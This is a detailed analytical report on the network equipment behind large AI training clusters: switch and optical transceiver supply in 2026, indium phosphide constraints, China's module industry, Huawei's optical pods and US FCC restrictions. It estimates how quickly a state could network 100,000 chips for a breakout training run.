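Meta's RoCE cluster, which trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, is among the best-documented training clusters. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, counts 24,576 H100s in 3,072 servers and 1,536 racks. Each rack held two eight-chip servers and one leaf switch. A pod had 192 racks, or 3,072 chips, joined by a non-blocking network that gave each chip 400 Gbit/s. The top tier joined eight pods but was oversubscribed by 1:7, so if every chip had sent data to another pod at once, each would have had about 57 Gbit/s.

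Meta avoided this bottleneck by matching the division of work to the network. Tensor parallelism, which produces the most traffic, stayed within a server. Pipeline parallelism linked 16 servers into one copy of the model, and data parallelism linked the copies. A pod had room for 24 copies, so the traffic between pods was mainly gradients. The run reached 41 percent of the chips' peak speed with 16,384 chips, compared with 43 percent with 8,192. Meta's engineers attribute the difference to smaller batches per copy, not to the network.

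A frontier run in 2024 thus did not need a non-blocking network throughout, but Meta later reduced the oversubscription between parts of a building from 1:7 to 1:2.8 to support training at larger scale (*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*). Llama 3.1 405B was also a dense model. For mixture-of-experts models, Meta confines traffic between experts to one zone of a building, as Li and colleagues explain.

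### OpenAI's clusters in 2026

Araujo and colleagues describe a newer cluster, which OpenAI uses to train frontier models. Each of its Nvidia GB200 chips has an 800 Gbit/s network card split into four 200 Gbit/s links. Switches from Nvidia and Broadcom form two tiers. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that clusters at a site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers run MRC, and that OpenAI's training networks have millions of links.

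With so many links, some are always failing. During one large run, links between leaf and spine switches failed several times a minute, but MRC moved the traffic to other paths so quickly that the run did not measurably slow. During a job on 50,000 chips, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links to servers, and training slowed by about 25 percent for a minute. In a job on 75,000 chips, operators rebooted four spine switches without stopping the run. Before MRC, losing a single link between a network card and its leaf switch would have crashed the job. A transceiver failure in the network card still crashes the job, though this is rare.

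OpenAI spent two years developing MRC with Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Nvidia. The specification is now public, but MRC requires recent network cards. A state with older equipment could train without it, as Meta did with Llama 3 in 2024, and accept more interruptions. Network switches and cables caused 8.4 percent of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, while faulty chips and their memory caused about half.

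### A hall wired for inference

A data hall built to run trained models may have thousands of chips but only low-bandwidth links between racks. NVIDIA publishes standard server designs with different amounts of network bandwidth. The design for the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100, has four chips per server and 200 Gbit/s per chip. NVIDIA recommends it for inference with medium-sized models and for training only small ones, in clusters of up to 128 chips. Designs for eight-chip servers provide up to 400 Gbit/s per chip, or 800 Gbit/s in NVIDIA's B300 version.

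Some inference halls, however, have high-bandwidth links. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a network design for 72-chip racks meant for both inference and training. Each tray in the rack has four 800 Gbit/s cards for the back-end network and a separate card for the front end. A hall built this way could start training without new network cards, even if its owner had only used it to serve a chatbot.

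Suppose a hall has 16,384 H100s in 2,048 eight-chip servers, with only one 400 Gbit/s network card per server. Training Llama 3.1 405B with Meta's settings would take about 6.2 seconds of computing per step. Each server would hold a sixteenth of the model and, in each step, send about 100 gigabytes to average its gradients at 16 bits per entry.

| Network | Time to exchange gradients | Share of full speed without overlap |
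|---|---|---|
| Eight cards per server, non-blocking | 0.25 seconds | 96% |
| One card per server, non-blocking | 2 seconds | 76% |
| One card per server, oversubscribed 1:8 between racks | 16 seconds | 28% |

These figures leave out congestion and the smaller traffic between pipeline stages, but they suggest that oversubscription does more harm than the missing cards. The quickest fix would be to keep one card per server and make the network between racks non-blocking. Connecting the 2,048 cards this way takes 96 switches with 64 ports each and at most 8,192 transceivers. The hall would already have some of this equipment.

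A full training network would require much more equipment, including seven more network cards in each server (14,336 in all), and some servers may not have slots for them. DeepSeek's design for 16,384 chips uses 768 switches. It puts the eight chips of each server on eight separate networks, and data crosses between networks inside a server. If all its links are optical, it needs 65,536 transceivers. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that the network would cost $72 million. They built only a smaller version, with just over 2,000 chips, and training ran as fast on it as on a conventional network. Oversubscription of 1:3 would reduce the full design to about 470 switches and 44,000 transceivers.

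The larger network would matter most for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek gave every chip its own 400 Gbit/s network card and still restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because traffic between servers was the bottleneck. A state short of time might prefer to train a dense model on the smaller network.

Training also needs storage to supply text and save the state of the run in case of a crash. For Llama 3, Meta used 7,500 storage servers that held 240 petabytes and could sustain 2 terabytes per second. Large jobs may also strain the power supply, and OpenAI starts them slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid.

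### Reusing parts from other halls

Much of this equipment can be moved to another hall. Network cards, storage servers, Ethernet switches and plug-in transceivers can work there if their speeds and connectors match. Co-packaged optics can move only with their switch, and copper cables may be the wrong length.

Buildings can also be reused. Meta emptied five neighboring data centers that were in service and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months (Meta, 2025). It moved thousands of racks while keeping its services running (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). A government willing to shut down services could presumably empty buildings faster.

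When chips from many halls are gathered into one, the switches that came with them may not be enough to connect them all. Suppose a state has 32 halls, each with 2,048 chips and its own non-blocking network of 96 switches. Together they have 65,536 chips and 3,072 switches, but a three-tier network for that many chips needs 5,120. If each switch can be split into 512 ports and each network card can split its connection eight ways, the existing 3,072 switches are exactly enough to connect all the chips in a two-tier network. The ConnectX-7 cards in DeepSeek's cluster can't split their connections this way. With such cards, the state could form four clusters of 16,384 chips using DeepSeek's design, or wait for another 2,048 switches and their transceivers.

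## Switch and optical transceiver supply

A company that orders network equipment in late 2026 faces a long wait. *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) quotes an analyst who hears of waits of 6, 12 or even 18 months for equipment that used to arrive in 30 to 45 days. Makers of the lasers inside optical transceivers have sold their output years ahead. These delays seem to support the premise that links take a long time to obtain, but only for paying customers. A state that took equipment from factories or other data centers would not have to queue, and its wait would depend on how much equipment it could reach.

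### Inside a transceiver

An optical transceiver depends on several components, each made by few companies. When a switch sends data, the transceiver's signal-processing chip cleans up the electrical signal, and a modulator encodes it in light from a laser. At the receiving end, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and another signal-processing chip corrects the distortion.

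| Part | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Laser | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric |
| Modulator | The laser makers, or chip factories such as Tower Semiconductor, GlobalFoundries and TSMC |
| Photodetector | Coherent, Broadcom, Macom |
| Amplifier and laser-driver chips | Marvell, Broadcom, Macom, Semtech |
| Signal-processing chip | Broadcom, Marvell, and Credo on a smaller scale |
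| Assembly and test | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent, Applied Optoelectronics, Fabrinet |

An 800 Gbit/s module typically sends data in eight parallel lanes. In many modules, each lane has its own laser, with the modulator on the same chip. Silicon photonics modules instead shine a steady laser into a silicon chip that contains the modulators, so one laser can feed several lanes. Both designs usually need indium phosphide lasers. Modules for distances up to about 100 meters can use gallium arsenide lasers, so a country short of indium phosphide could use them for many links within a data hall.

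Other transceiver parts are scarce besides lasers. Applied Optoelectronics, a transceiver maker in Texas, told investors in August 2026 that its output depended on factory capacity and on supplies of signal-processing and amplifier chips, according to 赵's *AAOI二季度营收同比增86.4%，数据中心收入破亿*. Some modules omit the signal-processing chip and leave its work to the switch, but not every switch can do this. Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026) links to a report that Marvell plans to buy Lumentum for $115 billion, a purchase that may make the supply chain more concentrated.

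### Switch chips and memory

Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco design most of the fast switch chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones for all four. Companies such as Arista, Celestica and Accton build Broadcom's chips into finished switches. A state cut off from TSMC could not quickly replace these chips, but it would need far fewer of them than transceivers, since most switches contain only one.

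Memory is the immediate shortage. Every switch needs memory for the small computer that controls it, and AI data centers have bought so much that memory prices have risen by 50 to 200 percent. Desmond reports that switch prices and lead times have risen sharply as a result. The shortage has also reduced transceiver sales. Applied Optoelectronics expected to lose $20 million to $25 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 because one customer couldn't get enough switches to use with the company's transceivers.

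This shortage would matter much less to a state that could commandeer memory. If a switch needs 32 gigabytes, 7,800 switches need about 250 terabytes, the amount in 125 AI servers with 2 terabytes each. The memory would have to be of the right type, and someone would still have to build the switches. But to equip a few thousand switches, a government might not need the 18 months that ordinary companies report waiting.

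### The indium phosphide bottleneck

Silicon guides light well but barely emits it. Indium phosphide emits light efficiently at wavelengths that travel through glass fiber with little loss. A substrate manufacturer grows a crystal of indium phosphide and slices it into thin wafers. A laser maker then deposits layers of related materials on each wafer, etches them, and cuts the wafer into thousands of laser chips.

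Many of the world's indium phosphide substrates come from Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan and from AXT, a US company with plants in China. AXT's order backlog grew from over $100 million to more than $500 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. That is almost seven quarters of revenue at the current rate, although the backlog includes multi-year agreements. AXT is rationing supplies to all its customers. In late November, Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described indium phosphide as "tightly constrained".

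Substrate production can grow fairly fast. AXT set out to double its capacity in 2026, had done so by August, and plans to double it again in 2027. It is also moving customers from 3-inch to 4-inch wafers and has begun pilot production of 6-inch wafers. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch wafer, so it can yield at least four times as many lasers, but laser makers first have to adapt their equipment to the larger size.

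Building a new laser factory takes longer. Michael Hurlston, Lumentum's chief executive, estimates three to five years, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年*. A new production line has to deposit very thin layers evenly across each wafer, and engineers may need many attempts before enough chips work. They then run sample lasers at high temperature, often for 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) or more, to see how they age. Module makers and their customers run further tests before they accept a new part.

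Expanding an existing plant can be much quicker. Lumentum increased capacity at its plant near Tokyo twelvefold in two years. Yicai's *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026) links to a report that optical expansion projects generally take one to three years. A government in a hurry could also skip some of the aging tests and accept more failures. OpenAI's experience suggests that a large run can survive many failed links if the network reroutes traffic quickly.

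China has required licenses to export indium phosphide since early 2025. AXT's sales of the material fell to $3.6 million in the second quarter of that year, before the first permits arrived in late June, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Sales recovered to $13.1 million in the next quarter and reached $54.3 million a year later. China approved another batch of exports in late May 2026, but Han (2026) reports in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that the relief was limited. AXT needs no license to sell within China, where it earned more than half its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

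The drop in AXT's sales shows how quickly a government can cut off the supply of substrates. A license refusal would hurt a state that depends on Chinese substrates without hurting China. The effect on transceivers would come later, because laser and module makers would still have wafers, chips and half-finished modules to use up.

### Orders and shortfalls in late 2026

Lumentum is sold out until early 2029. In October 2026, Hurlston told Bloomberg that the company could not meet about 70 percent of demand for some products until the end of 2027, or about 30 percent for others until the end of 2028. Six months earlier, he had expected capacity to be sold out only into 2028. Antipov (2026) reports in *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до 2029 года* that customers are already queuing for 2030. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) cites a November company filing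 that describes capacity for optoelectronic parts as effectively sold out.

Coherent has orders stretching into 2028, Eastmoney's *光通信景气爆棚！Coherent季度营收首破20亿美元* (2026) reports. The company sees no significant risk of oversupply before the end of that year.

Applied Optoelectronics reported a milder shortage in August. Customers wanted 20 to 40 percent more than it could supply, so 17 to 29 percent of demand went unmet. The gap was wider for its newest modules, which carry 1.6 Tbit/s. One customer ordered more than $200 million worth for fourth-quarter delivery, but the company could commit to only $70 million to $80 million, according to 권 (2026), in *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'*. The article also cites an estimate that supplies of some fast transceivers fall short of demand by as much as 60 percent.

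These figures come mostly from sellers, who benefit if investors believe demand is strong. Some of the demand may also be double-counted, since a buyer who fears a shortage can place the same order with two suppliers. But the shortage is probably real, because customers are paying in advance. Lumentum is paying AXT a $43.5 million deposit, with another to follow, to reserve substrates until the end of 2031, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum*. The Chinese laser maker Casela agreed to pay for its 2027 wafers before the year began in return for priority, according to Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT’s Tongmei*. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Lumentum in March 2026 under an agreement that includes access to future capacity. In November, a large cloud company signed a multi-year contract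 for transceivers, according to Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026).

Factories are producing more optical transceivers than ever, but large customers have already claimed most of them. Lumentum's revenue rose 136.5 percent in a year. Applied Optoelectronics' data center revenue rose from $43.9 million to $155.6 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). Bank of America expects the world market for optical transceivers to grow from under $13 billion in 2025 to $26 billion in 2026.

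Co-packaged optics won't end the shortage soon. Switches that use them need fewer lasers, but the lasers must be more powerful, and Lumentum already has more demand for these lasers than it can meet. According to 鲍, in *Lumentum电话会*, the company expects orders to increase in the second half of 2027 and its leading customer to deploy co-packaged optics at scale in 2028.

### Modules for 100,000 chips

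Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips in servers with no back-end network. A full network needs two to six transceivers per chip, depending on the design. A minimal network needs only half a transceiver per chip, with one network card per eight-chip server and halls of about 16,000 chips.

Applied Optoelectronics publishes unusually detailed capacity figures. According to 卜, in *美国光模块龙头AAOI电话会*, its combined monthly capacity for 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s modules was about 100,000 at the end of March 2026 and almost 200,000 in August. The company planned to reach 650,000 by the end of 2026 and 930,000 by the end of 2027. It can switch between the two speeds fairly easily because they use the same production lines and differ mainly in the final tests.

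| Network | Modules needed | Share of August 2026 monthly capacity | Share of capacity planned for end of 2026 | Share of capacity planned for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one card per server | 50,000 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Full, with copper to the leaf switches and two links per module | 200,000 | 100% | 31% | 22% |
| Full, two tiers with split ports | 400,000 | 200% | 62% | 43% |
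| Full, three tiers, all optical | 600,000 | 300% | 92% | 65% |

A three-tier network of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 chips, so the three-tier designs would form two clusters. The four networks would need about 600 to 7,800 switches.

In the second quarter of 2026, Applied Optoelectronics sold far fewer optical modules than it had the stated capacity to make. It sold $12.8 million of 800 Gbit/s modules, or about 11,000 to 21,000 modules at $600 to $1,200 each, and had not yet begun to ship faster ones. The company expected these sales to grow almost fivefold in the next quarter, which would still have left them far below its stated capacity. A state that seized the company's factories would have obtained far fewer modules than the capacity figures suggest.

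Sales at Innolight, the largest maker, provide a second check. It has about 27 percent of the market, which in a $26 billion year would mean sales of roughly $585 million a month. At $1,200 each, the modules for the four networks would cost between $60 million and $720 million, or about three days to five weeks of Innolight's sales. The most expensive network would use about ten days of world production. These estimates treat all modules as interchangeable, though some are too slow or have the wrong connectors.

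The amount of indium phosphide is also small. If each of 400,000 modules has eight lasers, the network needs 3.2 million lasers. If a laser chip covers a quarter of a square millimeter and a third of the chips work, a 3-inch wafer yields about 6,000 lasers, so about 530 wafers would be enough. The bottleneck can slow AI data center construction worldwide without preventing a determined state from equipping one cluster.

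### Buying, diverting and stripping

Commercial lead time is the time from a customer's order to delivery, and it depends largely on how many orders are ahead. Backlogs, deposits and long-term contracts are good evidence of this wait, and suggest that a new customer would wait 6 to 18 months for switches and might wait until 2028 or later for some optical parts. A proposed US ban on new Chinese modules could lengthen the wait, according to *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* (Li, 2026).

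A state that leaves an agreement might be unable to buy any switches or transceivers, because foreign suppliers could refuse to sell. How long it waited for equipment would then depend on domestic production and stocks, which are much less publicly documented. No government appears to have seized transceivers on this scale, so estimates of the wait have to rely on factory output and how quickly workers can move equipment.

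Diverting new production would be fastest for a state with large factories. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of commercial ones. Applied Optoelectronics plans to make 930,000 modules a month by the end of 2027, more than half of them in Texas. At that rate, its Texas plants could produce 400,000 modules in less than a month. The plants would still need signal-processing chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a state cut off from these imports could keep producing only until its stock of parts ran out. Finished modules awaiting export would help, but factories probably don't keep many of them for long during a shortage.

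A state without factories would have to take equipment from other data centers. Transceivers are easy to unplug. If a technician needs two minutes to remove, label and pack each one, 600,000 modules take 20,000 hours of work, or five days for 500 technicians working eight-hour shifts. Reinstalling the modules and running hundreds of thousands of fibers to them would probably take several weeks or more. Meta took months to convert five working data centers, but that also involved moving racks.

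Finding enough fast modules could be harder than removing them. In the second quarter of 2026, 100 Gbit/s modules still brought in 38 percent of Applied Optoelectronics' data center revenue, and 800 Gbit/s modules only 12 percent. Ordinary cloud data centers probably contain mostly slower modules. Existing AI clusters have plenty of fast ones, but taking them would disconnect the chips there. Stripping existing data centers would also yield few spare network cards. A full network for 100,000 chips needs 100,000 cards, mostly from Nvidia, and the cards in ordinary servers are too slow.

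The long waits for equipment used inside data centers apply mainly to a state that has neither factories to make it nor many fast data centers to take it from. A state with either could probably equip 100,000 chips within a few weeks to a few months, and sooner if it accepted the minimal network.

Any state could also order the equipment well before it breaks out, and then even an 18-month lead time need not add to its breakout time. The modules for the largest of the four networks would cost about $720 million, much less than 100,000 AI chips would cost.

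## China's production of optical transceivers and network equipment

Chinese companies supply more than half of the world's optical transceivers. If China had to network 100,000 AI chips quickly, it could probably divert enough transceivers within a few weeks. But the fastest transceivers contain lasers and signal-processing chips that come mostly from abroad. Losing access to these parts would limit expansion over several years more than it would limit the construction of a single cluster.

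### The exporters and their factories

Estimates of China's share differ because they measure different things. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies will have about 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts their share at nearly two-thirds of the units supplied and about 60 percent of revenue from data center modules. Seven of the ten largest vendors are Chinese, according to Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026). These figures seem to count companies by nationality, so they include modules that Chinese companies assemble abroad.

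China's optical transceiver industry owes its size largely to American customers. LightCounting's *Chinese transceiver vendors dominated the market in 2023* (2024) explains that demand within China drove the early growth, but sales to US cloud companies then lifted Innolight and a few others to record revenues. Innolight, based in Suzhou, sold more than $5 billion of data center optics in 2025, ahead of Eoptolink of Chengdu and the US company Coherent, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint Research ranks Coherent second, with 17 percent of market revenue compared with Innolight's 27 percent.

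Innolight's customers include Nvidia and Meta, and 권 reports that the United States accounted for 61.7 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research estimates that over 90 percent of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from faster modules, those of 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s, comes from abroad. US export controls have kept the best AI chips from Chinese cloud companies, whose less dense clusters mostly use modules of 100 or 400 Gbit/s. Unlike the other large makers, Accelink, a state-controlled company in Wuhan, sells mostly within China. It also makes some of its own laser chips.

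A government can requisition modules much more easily from factories on its own territory. Innolight and Eoptolink have built large automated lines in Thailand, where they often do the final assembly and testing for US orders. In a crisis, Thailand could refuse to let those modules go to China.

TrendForce's figures give a rough lower bound on the capacity China would keep. Three companies that export heavily to North America (Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group) have about 46 percent of world capacity, and all other Chinese makers have about 10 percent. If those others produce mainly at home, their factories alone would leave China with about a tenth of world capacity. The three exporters also have large factories in China, so the true figure lies somewhere between 10 and 56 percent.

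### Domestic and imported parts

China's position is strongest in assembly and weakest in the chips that go into the modules and switches.

| Part | Chinese supply | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, passive optics, module assembly | Much of the world's output | Coherent, Fabrinet and others |
| Steady lasers for silicon photonics | In volume production | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric |
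| Fast modulated lasers | Catching up at 100 Gbit/s per lane, further behind at 200 | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric |
| Signal-processing chips | Weak at high speeds | Broadcom, Marvell |
| Switch chips | Huawei's own designs, and Centec's up to 25.6 Tbit/s | Broadcom, Nvidia |
| Network cards | Interfaces built into Huawei's AI chips, and some separate cards | Nvidia |
| Test instruments | A few makers, notably Semight | Keysight, Anritsu |

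How hard a laser is to make depends on the speed of each lane rather than the total speed of the module. A 400 Gbit/s module typically has four lanes of 100 Gbit/s, an 800 Gbit/s module has eight lanes of 100 Gbit/s, and a 1.6 Tbit/s module has eight lanes of 200 Gbit/s. Fast lanes commonly use an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which has the modulator on the same chip. Yuanjie, a laser maker in Shaanxi province, had a 100 Gbit/s EML that passed customers' tests in 2025 and had developed a 200 Gbit/s version, but passing such tests does not show that a company can make millions of working lasers.

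Silicon photonics modules need only a steady, or continuous-wave (CW), laser instead of a fast one. Yuanjie was already shipping CW lasers in volume in 2025. Foreign factories often make the silicon chips that hold the modulators, but these chips don't require the most advanced manufacturing processes.

TrendForce puts the Chinese share of world production capacity for EMLs and CW lasers combined at 16 percent in 2025 and expects it to reach 28 percent by 2028. China therefore assembles far more modules than it could equip with its own lasers.

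The dependence is mutual. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) notes that much of the packaging and many of the substrates and passive components come from China. By withholding rare earths, China could also cut off supplies of indium phosphide parts and of optical isolators, which stop reflected light from returning to the laser. Cignal AI calls this "mutually assured destruction". The threat might deter other governments from cutting China off in peacetime. It would probably deter them less once China had openly broken an agreement, because they might then accept heavy economic losses to slow China down.

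Signal-processing chips look like the hardest part of a transceiver to replace. Innolight and Eoptolink buy theirs from Broadcom and Marvell. The first chips for 800 Gbit/s modules used a 7-nanometer process, which China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, can run in limited volume. SMIC could therefore make a substitute in principle, but it would compete with AI chips for the same production lines. The other option is linear pluggable optics (LPO), which are modules without a signal-processing chip. Huawei designs its own switches and AI chips, so it can make them work with LPO modules.

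A state using slower links also needs less capable switch chips. Centec, an independent designer in Suzhou, has a 25.6 Tbit/s chip with half the capacity of the switches in OpenAI's 2026 clusters. That is enough for 64 ports at 400 Gbit/s, the port count and speed that Meta and DeepSeek used in 2024. China would need newer foreign chips only to build faster networks or to connect the same number of AI chips with fewer switches. It is less clear whether Centec could produce several thousand chips quickly, because it also depends on outside factories.

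Network cards matter less for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C has its own scale-out connection of 400 Gbit/s, so it doesn't need the separate card that accompanies each chip in an Nvidia training cluster. For Nvidia chips in servers without enough cards, China could get more from companies such as Jaguar Microsystems, which has developed a 400 Gbit/s card. Engineers would have to adapt the software and make sure each card worked reliably in large data exchanges.

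Module makers also depend on foreign test instruments, but a ban on imports would hurt them more slowly here. They use the instruments to check every lane before shipment, and those already in a factory would keep working, so a ban would hamper new production lines more than existing ones. Semight, in Suzhou, said in its 2025 prospectus that it could supply all the core instruments for testing 1.6 Tbit/s modules.

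### Huawei's optical pods

Huawei makes up for weaker AI chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks into one scale-up group. Nvidia's comparable GB200 system connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables. Huawei's system is too large for copper, so it uses optical links.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), counted 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gbit/s in each system, or 18 per chip:

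- 5,376 for the scale-up network, with seven links per chip and a transceiver at each end
- 1,536 for the scale-out network, or four per chip

The full system performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it uses 3.9 times as much power, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a country with plentiful power and a large optics industry but limited access to advanced chips. Because the modules are the LPO type, Huawei also doesn't need almost 7,000 foreign signal-processing chips that each system would otherwise use.

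*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's own description of the system, lists each chip's bandwidth within the pod as 392 gigabytes per second each way. Nvidia's GB200 has 900, but it also computes about three times as fast, so Huawei's system has more bandwidth relative to its computing power. Huawei's system can also spread tensor and expert parallelism over 384 chips without using the slower scale-out network.

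A pod of this kind comes with most of the equipment that an inference hall would otherwise lack. At 30 percent of peak speed, one CloudMatrix 384 would pass a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Huawei's engineers reported this level of utilization in 2025 for training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. A state that had installed such pods to serve a chatbot could train on each of them, and would need additional modules mainly to connect the pods to each other.

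In September 2025, Huawei announced two much larger successors. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for late 2026, joins 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, and the Atlas 960, scheduled for late 2027, joins 15,488 in 220 cabinets. Huawei rates the Atlas 950 at 8 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision. If its 16-bit speed is half of that, as is common, one pod has the computing power of about 4,000 H100s and could pass 10^24 FLOP in nine or ten days. One pod would still need about a year to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so even a state with such pods would have to pool several of them for a frontier run.

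Larger pods also need more reliable links. Huawei says it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their reach to over 200 meters. The UB-Mesh design by Liao and colleagues instead reduces the number of optical transceivers by connecting neighboring chips directly, mostly over short copper cables, and using optics only for longer distances. Liao and colleagues calculate that it needs 93 percent fewer transceivers and 98 percent fewer large switches than a conventional Clos network. If transceivers became scarce, Huawei could therefore build a network that needed far fewer of them, but engineers would have less freedom in how they divide up the work.

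### US restrictions in 2026

The United States has considered restricting Chinese optics, citing concern that equipment in American data centers could be used to steal or disrupt data. This concern has little to do with limiting China's AI training, but the restrictions could change how many modules Chinese companies make, where they make them and who buys them.

After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in October 2025, Washington shelved several measures against Chinese technology. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that these included restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centers. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, kept expanding its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and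 new equipment on the list can't get it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the list used to name particular companies but has included whole categories of foreign-made products since December 2025, starting with drones. The FCC added consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July.

In June 2026, the US added Innolight to a separate list of companies with alleged links to China's military, Electronics360 reports. Innolight disputes the designation, which did not put it on the Covered List.

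On July 22, the FCC voted to stop authorizing new devices that contain certain parts from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei and ZTE. The order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), applies to "logic-bearing hardware", which includes any part that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Supporters gave optical transceivers as an example. The order covers only parts from companies listed by name, and the FCC declined for now to bar parts from every company subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Devices already authorized stayed on the market.

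In early August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a broader measure that would ban imports of new Chinese transceivers. The agency wanted it to take effect before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). TrendForce thought that models with existing authorization might be exempt, but that the rule could extend to co-packaged optics and to switches containing Chinese parts. Cignal AI questioned the comparison of transceivers to Huawei's telecom equipment, since transceivers have no external management connection.

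In mid-September, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reported that the FCC's final rules left out Chinese transceivers, and Lee and Cheng (2026) ran a similar headline, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. But those rules concerned parts from companies on the Covered List, not the import ban that the FCC was reportedly drafting. That same month, Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) still described the ban as a possible next step that the FCC had not announced.

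The ban was still under consideration on November 10. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that Microsoft had met with White House officials to argue against it. The delay fits the explanation in Zhou's *Small Agency, Big Reach* (2026) that the administration uses the FCC because FCC measures attract less attention than export controls, but wants to avoid harming supplies that American companies depend on. Counterpoint Research estimates that Western makers could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within 12 to 24 months.

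A ban could shorten or lengthen China's breakout time. TrendForce expects newer Chinese suppliers to lose access to export markets and sell mainly at home, leading to oversupply and lower prices there. That would leave China with more spare capacity and perhaps larger stocks. But TrendForce also expects the leading makers to build more factories in Southeast Asia or the United States and to find parts outside China, which would put some of their output beyond the Chinese government's reach.

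### Turning exports inward

The case for a quick diversion rests on the size of the industry. Cignal AI counts more than 42 million data center modules of 400 Gbit/s or faster shipped worldwide in 2025, or about 3.5 million a month. For 100,000 chips, the minimal network needs 50,000 modules and the largest conventional network needs 600,000. Building new CloudMatrix systems with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take 128,000 Ascend chips and about 2.3 million modules. The table applies different Chinese shares to the 2025 total.

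| Supply available to China | Modules per month | 50,000 modules | 600,000 modules | 2.3 million modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese makers, including plants abroad (56%) | 2 million | 1 day | 9 days | 5 weeks |
| Limited by Chinese laser capacity (16%) | 560,000 | 3 days | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| Only makers outside the three big exporters (10%) | 350,000 | 4 days | 7 weeks | 6 to 7 months |

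These are rough estimates. World production has grown since 2025, which would shorten the times. But the smaller makers probably produce a larger share of slow modules than the exporters do, and some of the world's modules use gallium arsenide lasers, so Chinese EMLs and CW lasers might support fewer than 560,000 modules a month. The last column applies only to new pods, because Ascend chips already in a CloudMatrix system have their modules.

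The modules that China exports would be useful in its own clusters, even though these tend to have slower links. Many 800 Gbit/s modules consist of two 400 Gbit/s channels and can connect to two slower ports with the right cable. Some switches reject modules that their manufacturer hasn't approved, but Huawei and other Chinese switch makers could remove this restriction from their products.

The opposing argument, that factories can't assemble modules without imported parts, holds for production over a year or more. If Broadcom and Marvell stopped selling signal-processing chips and Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric stopped selling lasers, most of China's 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s lines would eventually have to stop or change designs. Kwon also notes that China's self-sufficiency is low for some advanced optical components.

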